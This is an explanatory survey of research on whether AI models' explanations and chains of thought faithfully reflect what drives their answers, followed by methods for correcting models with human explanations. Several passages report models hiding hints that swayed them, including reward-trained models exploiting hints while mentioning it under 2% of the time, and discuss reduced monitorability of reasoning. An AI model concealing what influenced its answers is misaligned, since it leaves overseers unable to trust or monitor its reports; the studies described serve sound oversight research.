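Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this text as it produces the answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer but need not. Lanham and colleagues tested whether it does in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the written steps. A model might also have silently corrected an inserted mistake. The effect varied a great deal between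 tasks.

An explanation given after the answer cannot have caused the answer, but it can still be faithful. The question is still in the model's context and the same weights process it again, so whatever influenced the answer could also influence the explanation.

Researchers can also examine the activations inside a model's network instead of relying on the model's own words. In activation patching, they replace some of the activations for one input with those for another. For example, they might run a model on "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. This gives direct evidence of what the answer depends on, but the evidence is about particular layers and positions in the text, and somebody still has to put it into words, which can introduce errors. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language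 Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that the standard written labels for patterns inside one model were noisy enough that a trained model's descriptions were slightly better at predicting when the patterns would be active.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness plants something in the question that the model ought to mention if it uses it. Young applied it to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

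1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example, that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer has changed to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. A judge, which is another language model, reads the chain of thought in each influenced case and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

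The faithfulness rate is how often a model acknowledges a hint that influenced it. The rate was 69.7% across 10,276 influenced cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used made little difference.

The result depended heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and used a panel of three models only when it found none.

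| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

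The gap for the professor's opinion can arise when a model writes that the professor favours C, claims to work the problem out independently, and arrives at C. The word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a reader would conclude that the professor's opinion had made no difference.

An earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), introduced these six types of hint (the sixth moves the wrong answer to first place) and found lower rates of acknowledgement. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time in that study and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but the difference doesn't show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and broader judging, and may have tested a different version of the model. Chen and colleagues also found that models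 taught to exploit hints through training by reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young also searched separately for mentions of the hint in the chain of thought and in the final response. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained one, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who sees only the final response therefore misses most of the mentions. Young interprets the difference as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so some may have left out the hint because they weren't asked for reasons.

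Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on ordinary benchmarks. A model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably serves to justify an answer that the model favoured for some other reason. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

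### Changing the factor that the explanation cites

Researchers can also start from the explanation. If the houseplant system cites drooping leaves, they can describe the same plant with upright leaves and see whether the system still recommends water. If it does, the drooping leaves were not necessary for the recommendation.

That does not quite prove that the explanation is unfaithful. Perhaps the system recommends water if the leaves are drooping or yellow, and this plant's leaves were both. Either symptom would then have been enough on its own, like Alice's sunbathing and her visit to the tanning salon, so removing one doesn't change the recommendation even though the system relies on both. To detect this, researchers have to change several features together.

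The changed case also has to make sense. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier method, which changes one feature at a time, produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer to an impossible case is poor evidence of how it treats possible ones. Other methods insert random words into a question, and many of those words are irrelevant to how the model decides.

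### Predicting other answers

Mayne and colleagues based their test on simulatability. They argue that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the system's answers to similar questions. They used language models as the readers, which let them test far more explanations than they could have with people.

They drew questions from seven datasets. Six contained records of people, and the task was to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, an employee's resignation, an income above $50,000 or a bank customer's response to a marketing campaign. The seventh contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. For each record, they found a similar one that differed in at most two features, so both cases were realistic. They generated the dilemmas in pairs. This produced 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

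They evaluated 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered the first question in a pair, explained its answer, and separately answered the second question. Five language models then tried to predict the second answer. They did this once after seeing only the first question and its answer, and once after also reading the explanation. If A₀ is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

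NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG was about 35%. A score of 1 would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they lowered accuracy.

| Model explaining itself | Readers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | Cases where all five readers were wrong despite the explanation |
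|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models did worst, but above a fairly modest size, being larger made no clear difference, and giving models more time to reason helped little. Models could score well without being good at the tasks, because an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. Qwen 3 32B had one of the highest scores for its explanations, although its predictions were right only 55% of the time on the six datasets with known answers.

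For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared the explanation in the final response with the chain of thought. The final explanations helped readers more, perhaps because they were short (135 words on average, compared with 722) and the prompt had asked for them. Young's results seem to favour the chain of thought, but the two tests measure different things. A chain of thought can be more likely than a final explanation to mention a particular hint and still be a worse summary of how a model usually decides.

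Some of the gain may have little to do with self-knowledge. Without explanations, readers predicted too often that a small change in the question would change the answer. One reader, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations cut that rate to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit, but any confident argument for the first answer might make a reader expect the same answer again.

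### Explanations written by other models

To separate self-knowledge from general plausibility, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They also excluded readers from the explaining model's own family. If the original explanations contained no self-knowledge, substitutes from equally capable models should have worked just as well.

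Other models' explanations worked slightly less well than a model's own in every family. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models', and smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. The Gemma models write no separate chain of thought, so the advantage of a model's own explanations cannot come only from rereading its chain of thought.

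In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, and Claude's on a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers switched to an employee who had more education and had been at the company longer, the two models gave different answers. All five readers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

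These results support a more limited conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. By the figures above, other models' explanations delivered about 88% to 95% of the gain, so any capable model that could think of a sensible reason for the answer could provide most of what helped the readers. Self-knowledge added between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The experiment also can't show that a model looked back at the computation behind its answer. GPT-5.2 might generally treat time at a company as important, both when it predicts and when it explains, and that would be enough to give its own explanations an advantage.

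### Where the explanations still mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict the wrong answer after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

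The label is somewhat broader than it sounds, because it can apply even when no reader would have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict. Models also sometimes answer the same question differently by chance, but this accounts for only a minority of the failures. A reader who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice what its explanations achieved.

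Scores differed widely between subjects. Mean NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the crash dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so readers would have done better to ignore its explanations. Models may be less faithful about questions on which their training encourages particular answers. However, the researchers found little sign that models were concealing social prejudice in the income predictions, where changes in education made misleading explanations more common but changes in race, sex or age did not.

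### How the good and bad results fit together

Tests with planted hints show that models often leave out something that changed their answer, while Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help readers on average. Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose the houseplant system bases its answer on the state of the leaves in 95 cases out of 100 and on the opinion of the owner's neighbour in the other 5, but always cites the leaves. Someone who believed its explanations would predict nearly all of the 95 correctly. A hint test would count only the 5 cases in which the neighbour's opinion determined the answer, so the system's faithfulness rate would be zero.

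The tests also put models in different situations. A good answer shouldn't depend on a hint, and models have presumably seen few explanations in which someone admits to copying from an answer key. By contrast, a model has no obvious reason to misreport how it used a patient's cholesterol. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how faithfulness in harmless cases relates to faithfulness when a model has an incentive to hide something. They also object to hint tests because the most capable models increasingly ignore hints, which leaves little to measure. Young's study still had enough to measure, since its hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

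Which result matters more depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know roughly how a model treats loan applications can benefit from an NSG of one third. A safety team that reads a model's reasoning to catch rare misconduct needs to know about the exceptions. Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable if an observer can use it to detect such behaviour. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, because a model can write nothing false and still omit a fact the monitor needs. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in its GPT-6 Astra model. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning became less truthful, since shorter or vaguer reasoning would also give a monitor less information.

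### Training models to describe themselves

If ordinary training does not make explanations faithful, developers can add training that does. Li and colleagues first ran experiments on a model to find out what its answers depended on, and then trained a language model to report the results. Training minimised

L = −average over questions q of log p(E | q)

where E is the answer that the experiments gave to q. The loss falls as the trained model assigns a higher probability to the correct description.

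One task was to describe what would happen to the model's answer if a hint were removed from a multiple-choice question. Another was to describe what would happen if activations from a different sentence replaced some of the model's own. The table shows how often the whole description was correct for one target model, Qwen3-8B.

| Model giving the description | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
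|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to describe Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to describe itself | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had arranged for about half of the answers to change. Training greatly improved its predictions, and Qwen learned to describe itself better than Llama learned to describe Qwen.

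Li and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in ways that another model cannot. In a third task, however, they trained several models to describe what patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B responded to, such as the names of cities. The closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, a difference within the margin of error. So the advantage seems to come from having similar internals, which a nearly identical model can also have.

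Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, in which case the explanations in the training data describe an earlier version of the model. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original model fixed and asking about that version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when the model has to explain its current self. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for drifting away from that behaviour, but it still drifted a little.

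Surprisingly, the trained model described its new behaviour more accurately than the old behaviour in its training data. When the two differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on judgements about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and 63% on decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty on drift, its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

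Activation patching suggests that the trained model uses some of the same computation to answer and to explain, which may be the reason for the effect. On the hint questions, changes to the activations that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. In a version where the researchers generated new labels throughout training, the effect persisted when 30% of the labels were wrong but disappeared at 40%.

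The model could also explain behaviour it had learned separately. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and it correctly described the effect of a hint on 90.5% of those questions. A developer might use this to find unintended changes after further training, since the model could report them without new labels.

Each of these models learned only one kind of explanation, about a single cue that the researchers had already identified. A model that can predict what would happen without a hint may be no better at reporting, unprompted, which of a hundred details influenced its answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers a simpler account of some apparent introspection. It trained Qwen3-8B to begin its response to each of 500 questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards the model could answer "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never practised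 that question. It seems to have learned to associate each prompt with certain words, which it produces whether asked to respond or to predict its response. A model could describe itself correctly this way without inspecting anything.

Li and colleagues advise checking self-descriptions against experiments when the stakes are high. They also warn that better explanations could lead people to trust models too much.

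### When several explanations fit

Sometimes more than one explanation fits what a system does. Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, illustrates a related problem with 10,000 simulated credit scores, computed as

850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Li trained several kinds of model to predict the scores and used SHAP, a common feature attribution method, to find how much each feature contributed. All the models had low errors, but their attributions differed.

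| Source of the scores | History | Inquiries | Delinquencies | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 31.25 | 37.5 | 24 | 25 |
| Random forest | 29.6 | 35.8 | 22.4 | 24 |
| Convolutional network | 35.4 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 31.4 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 23.7 |

The convolutional network's attributions rank delinquencies above utilisation, the reverse of their order in the formula. Someone with only the data and the models could not tell which ranking was right. Pan Li concludes that no single explanation is safe to rely on and proposes combining several.

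This conclusion is about explanations of credit scores. Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data, whereas this section has so far used the word for explanations that match what the system relies on. If a loan applicant wants to know why the convolutional network rejected her, the network's own row may be exactly right, even if it misstates what credit scores depend on. Averaging it with the other rows would make the explanation more accurate about credit but less accurate about the network.

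Li also proves a result that applies to both senses. Suppose an explanation predicts almost as well as the thing it simplifies, with an average loss within ε, but its average loss is at least δ higher on some group of cases. If the mix of cases shifts so that a fraction λ now comes from that group, the explanation's extra loss is at least λδ − ε. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.2, that is 0.08. A simplified explanation of a houseplant system might work well until the system's users start to grow cacti. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped less when the questions they compared differed in more features.

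Several explanations can also fit all the answers anyone has seen from a system. If every plant so far had leaves that were both drooping and yellow, "it waters plants with drooping leaves" and "it waters plants with yellow leaves" would predict its answers equally well. Testing a plant with only one of the symptoms can help tell them apart. If both symptoms matter, an explanation that mentions only the drooping is incomplete, and it misleads a listener who infers that colour makes no difference. To be faithful, a partial explanation must cite a factor that affects the answer without suggesting that other influential factors are irrelevant. It should also make clear which cases it covers.

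Behaviour alone cannot always settle which explanation of a system is correct. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* summarises Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and do not reveal how it works inside. For example, one system that gives advice on houseplants might apply a memorised rule about drooping leaves, while another might use the leaves to estimate how dry the soil is. If both gave the same advice about every plant, an owner could predict that advice from either explanation. But the systems might respond differently if she said the soil was soaking wet, because only the second has an estimate of moisture to correct. To find out which kind of system she was using, researchers would have to change its activations and observe the effect.

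## Turning a person's explanation into something a system can use

The owner of the sick houseplant has replied that the soil is soaking wet and that leaves also droop when roots rot. To use this reply next week or on another plant, a system has to store it in some form, and the form determines how much of the information is kept. The table shows four possible forms.

| Form | What a system might keep | What goes missing |
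|---|---|---|
| Limit on the inputs | Drooping leaves are irrelevant | They do matter when the soil is dry |
| Rule | If the leaves droop and the soil is wet, do not recommend water | Root rot, the reason for the rule |
| Corrected concept | Soil moisture is high | The link between drooping and root rot |
| Stored sentence | "Leaves also droop when roots rot" | The wet soil, and when to use the sentence |

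### Marking what should not matter

Limits on the inputs ask little of the person, who only has to point at something. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built a training method around them called explanatory interactive learning. Their program, CAIPI, repeats four steps:

1. The model picks an unlabelled example, usually one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts the label and shows the person its prediction with a feature attribution.
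3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the attribution highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts. This is the explanation correction.
4. CAIPI turns the correction into new training examples and retrains the model.

The attributions come from LIME, a method that alters parts of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. (The name CAIPI is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes.)

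CAIPI makes the new examples, called counterexamples, by copying the original, replacing a marked part with random or substitute content, and keeping the label. If the model recognised a diseased leaf by the tray it lay on, the copies would show the same leaf on other trays, still labelled "diseased", so the tray would no longer predict the label. A correction that marks m parts adds c × m examples, where c is the number of copies made for each marked part.

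CAIPI collects corrections to a model's explanation only when the model's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, it collects only the correct label, so it would not use the houseplant owner's reason.

Labels alone sometimes can't show which rule a person has in mind, as Teso and Kersting demonstrated with small images of 25 coloured squares. An image was positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if the three middle squares of the top row all had different colours. Every image in their data met both conditions or neither, so adding labels could not separate the two rules. Without corrections, a model that favoured rules with few inputs leaned towards the top-row rule. It moved clearly towards the corner rule when a simulated person marked the other squares as irrelevant. The corrections hardly changed a similar model without that preference.

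### Penalising the wrong reasons

If small changes to a model's inputs or activations change its output smoothly, as they do in a neural network, developers can build the correction into the training objective instead. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, adapted an earlier method of this kind. Training minimises

L = −Σ_n Σ_k c_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂h_nd Σ_k c_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

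The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For image n and class k, y_nk is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, ŷ_nk is the probability the model assigns to that class, and c_k gives extra weight to rare classes. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

The middle term encodes the person's correction. A_nd is 1 if she has marked region d of the image as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. h_nd is the network's activation for that region. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. The term therefore penalizes sensitivity to regions she has marked as irrelevant, and λ₁ sets how large the penalty is.

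Schramowski and colleagues tested both methods on datasets with misleading cues. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Test | Correction method | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing with decoy patches | One counterexample per image | 48% | 82% |
| Clothing with decoy patches | Three counterexamples per image | 48% | 85% |
| Clothing with decoy patches | Gradient penalty | 48% | 85% |
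| Photographs, with source tags on the horses | Gradient penalty | 78% | 73% |
| Sugar beet leaves, original background | Gradient penalty | 99% | 95% |
| Sugar beet leaves, background replaced by the average colour of whole images | Gradient penalty | 50% | 82% |

The clothing pictures came from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images in ten classes. Each picture had a small patch in one corner whose shade matched the class in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that relied on the patch therefore did badly on the test images, and corrections helped a lot.

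The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, another standard dataset, and the network sorted them into five classes. Only the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text in the lower left corner, and the uncorrected network used the tag to recognise horses. After correction it ignored the tag, and its accuracy fell by five points.

This drop in score can mean that the penalty worked. The horse pictures in the test also carried the tag, so a network could still get them right by reading it. A network that ignores the tag can't use that shortcut, but it may do better on horses photographed by anyone else. The test pictures can't prove that the penalty worked, however, because the score would also have fallen if the penalty had made the network worse at recognizing horses.

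The sugar beet study provides better evidence. A network had to tell healthy leaf discs from infected ones in images that recorded many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy seemed suspiciously high. The attributions showed that, for infected discs, the network relied on the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a good reason for a classification, so the researchers penalised sensitivity to everything outside the leaf.

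On the original images, accuracy fell to 95%. Without the original background, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing between two classes, while the corrected one reached 82%. The benefit depended on how the researchers removed the cue. When they filled the background with the average colour of backgrounds only, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%.

A correction may also fail to work fully. A second network used ordinary colour images of the same leaves, and these images contain less information about disease. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network still relied on the background to some extent at every value.

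In the clothing test, the simulated person marked every irrelevant part and made no mistakes, but real people would miss some irrelevant parts. Both methods also depend on faithful attributions.

People do seem to care when an AI gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Schramowski and colleagues had 106 people watch a simulated AI learn a simple rule about black and white squares, improving from 50% accuracy to 100%. Participants' trust that it had learned the right rule rose with its accuracy when it gave correct explanations or none, but did not rise significantly when its explanations settled on the wrong squares.

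### Marking what should matter

Ruling out a wrong reason doesn't guarantee that the model will find the right one. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) have people highlight the part of an image that justifies its label, such as the beak that distinguishes two nearly identical species of blue bird. They argue that pointing to one right reason is easier than listing every wrong one, and that developers who already know about a misleading cue can remove it from the data.

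Schramowski and colleagues argue the opposite for science. Even an expert may not know what early infection looks like in a leaf with no visible spots, but she can be sure that the jelly is irrelevant. The easier kind of correction therefore depends on what the person knows.

Tao and Shokri also think that the gradient penalty works poorly because two goals conflict. One update may push the network's weights towards better answers while the penalty pushes them back. Their method alternates between the goals. It first trains the whole network on labels as usual. It then blanks out everything except the highlighted region and trains one added layer to make the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the masked image.

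With 50 simple drawings of foxes and cats, average accuracy was 59.4% for training on labels alone, 61.0% with the gradient penalty and 75.0% with the new method. With 60 bird photographs, the figures were 68.4%, 74.9% and 86.0%. Tao and Shokri write that the penalty rarely beats labels alone, but its average accuracy was higher in four of the nine tests with balanced classes. The difference in those four was always smaller than the typical variation between runs.

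They also estimate the cost. A crowd worker charges about 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box around something in it. If each explained drawing needs both, 50 of them cost $2.40 and give an accuracy of 75.0%, while 500 drawings with only labels cost $6.00 and give 75.4%. But 300 explained drawings cost $14.40 and give 84.8%, compared with 83.7% for 1,000 drawings with only labels at $12.00. At these prices, explanations save money mainly when data is scarce, as it is for rare diseases.

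All these markings treat a feature as either relevant or not, but people often mean something in between. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, let a person say how much a feature should contribute. If the correct output for an example is y and the person thinks one feature should contribute R, the method adds a copy of the example to the training data, with that feature set to a neutral value and the target set to y − R.

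Suppose a program gives a plant a thirst score of 5, and drooping leaves account for 4 of those points. The owner accepts the total but thinks the leaves should account for only 1. The method adds a copy of the plant with upright leaves and a score of 4. CAIPI could only record that the leaves were irrelevant, so its copy would have upright leaves and a score of 5.

Michiels and colleagues tried this on records of passengers from the *Titanic*. They aren't experts on the disaster, but they knew the phrase "women and children first" and turned it into contributions for sex and age. The resulting model predicted survival better than one corrected with CAIPI, where the user could only mark features to ignore. In another of their tests, CAIPI's errors grew without limit, but the simulated expert in that test kept marking a feature as irrelevant when it had some influence, which a careful person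 would not have done. Nobody has measured how long it takes real experts to put numbers on their reasons.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

People can't explain every judgment by highlighting part of the input. For example, a person may judge that a sentence does not describe a marriage because a certain word is missing. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes BabbleLabble, a system that lets people write such reasons in English. It converts each reason into a labelling function, a small program that reads an example and returns 1 for "yes", −1 for "no" or 0 if the reason doesn't apply.

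In one case, the task was to decide whether two people named in a news sentence were married. The sentence concerned Joan Ridsdale, who received a tax bill when her husband Gordon died. The explanation was that the answer is yes "because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". BabbleLabble processes an explanation like this as follows:

1. A parser with 200 hand-written grammar templates produces every labelling function that the explanation could mean. It skips words it does not recognise.
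2. A filter discards any function that gives the wrong answer for the example the person was explaining.
3. Further filters discard functions that give every example the same label or duplicate another function. If several readings of one explanation remain, BabbleLabble keeps the one that applies to the fewest examples.
4. The surviving functions label thousands of new examples. When they disagree, a statistical model weighs their votes, estimating each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others.
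5. An ordinary classifier trains on the resulting labels.

The second step is a quick check that the parser has understood the explanation. If someone writes that "his wife" comes "right before" a name, the parser might interpret "right" as either "immediately" or "on the right-hand side". In the original sentence, "his wife" is to the left of the name, so the check rejects the second reading. Across three tasks, the filters removed more than 95% of the incorrect readings.

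The table compares the F1 scores (from 0 to 100) of classifiers trained with 30 explanations and classifiers trained on labels alone.

| Task | 30 explanations | 30 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two people married? | 50.1 | 15.5 | Between 3,000 and 10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 42.3 | 32.1 | Just over 1,000 |
| Does this enzyme act on this protein? | 47.3 | 39.3 | Just over 150 |

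Because the rules label many examples, the classifier can also learn from words that nobody mentioned. It scored 4.3 points higher on average than the rules' weighted votes.

To help them, the people in these tests received a list of the operations that the parser understood. For the disease task, the explanations were existing computer rules translated into English, so the reasons were already in a form that a program could follow. Estimating accuracy from agreement also has a weakness, because rules that share a mistake will agree with one another and so seem accurate.

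BabbleLabble's users had to phrase their explanations in ways its grammar covered. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) replaced the grammar with a neural network that translates an explanation directly into a labelling function. It argues that a more accurate parser would let people write more loosely and include more information. Language models can now write a program from almost any description. But a looser description leaves more for the model to fill in, and a program that handles the original example correctly may still be wrong about others. For example, "wet soil means don't water" is right for the sick houseplant but wrong for a water lily.

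### Correcting a named concept

A radiologist who disagrees with a model's diagnosis may object to one thing it thinks it has found, such as a bone spur that is really a flaw in the image. She can correct that finding directly if the model's answer passes through a list of named findings. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build such models in two parts. One part, g, turns an image x into values for a list of concepts, and the other, f, computes the answer from those values alone:

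ŷ = f(g(x))

If she changes "bone spur" from present to absent, the model recomputes f and updates its answer. She doesn't have to retrain anything or explain what a bone spur implies, because f has already learned that. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) defines a correction as a pair consisting of a concept's position in the list and its new value.

Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly better than a standard network (an error of 0.418 compared with 0.441 on a scale of four grades) but misidentified more birds (19.9% compared with 17.5%). Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the grading error to about 0.3.

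The correction changes only what the model has recorded about the patient. Correcting the value for swelling can improve the diagnosis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, as long as the two usually occur together. The method fails if the network can also use the image without going through the concepts. A model that uses both the concepts and the raw image may keep relying on the supposed bone spur after she has deleted it.

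When the two parts train together, the value for "bone spur" may also come to carry other details that help with the answer. Those details are lost when a person corrects the value to a plain yes or no. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of some jointly trained models dipped partway through a series of valid corrections, while models trained to keep unrelated information out of their concepts improved steadily.

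A correction takes the user a moment, but other people must first choose the concepts and record their values for thousands of training images. The labellers often disagreed about the birds, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. Someone who correctly tells this model that a crow has white wings could therefore make it less likely to answer "crow".

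Newer models need less preparation because their concepts are phrases. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes fixing an answer by setting the activation of "a sign that says barbershop" to zero. It also reports a control that changed the same number of concepts but scrambled which ones, and concludes that corrections help because the concepts' names match what the model uses.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a model describe an image in words and classify it from the description. Adding one concept to the description raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the image's correct class. A user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have chosen it, so the result is better evidence that the classifier uses its descriptions than that ordinary users could correct it.

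### TeachMe: keeping the sentence

None of these forms could hold "leaves also droop when roots rot" unless someone had designed a place for it in advance. A system can instead store the sentence in English and give it to a language model when it seems relevant. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that does this, as a modern version of what TEIRESIAS attempted.

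TeachMe turns each possible answer to a question into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny." A language model generates a few premises that should imply the statement. The model then classifies each premise as true or false, and TeachMe rejects any argument with a premise classified as false. It scores the remaining arguments, called proofs in the paper, and returns the answer whose proof scores highest. The answer therefore depends on the proof by construction, but nothing explains why the model generated those premises.

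In the paper's example, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user objected that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answered yes, now because a penny is made of copper and a magnet can attract copper, which exposed the underlying mistake. When the user rejected the claim about magnets and copper, TeachMe answered that a magnet cannot attract a penny.

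TeachMe stored two sentences in its memory: "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper." When the user later asked about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieved the second sentence and answered correctly, though the language model's weights had never changed.

For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five sentences that share words with it and adds them to the model's context. The model could still leave them out of its proof, so TeachMe also makes it attempt a separate proof starting from each retrieved sentence. With one unrestricted attempt, this gives up to six proofs for each possible answer.

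The main test used school science questions. A simulated user went through 4,957 of them and, whenever TeachMe was wrong, supplied the most important fact from the dataset's explanation. Accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. The same language model answering directly, without proofs, scored 75.2%. Also supplying facts for the practice questions TeachMe had answered correctly would have added less than one point.

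Eight members of the researchers' organisation then taught TeachMe themselves. Each spent an average of 19 minutes correcting it on five questions, with between two and three corrections per question. Accuracy on 26 hidden questions rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers across all eight users, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The test was favourable because the hidden questions depended on the same five facts as the practice questions. In the sample that the researchers checked, about 20% of the new right answers had bad proofs, so TeachMe had reached them by luck.

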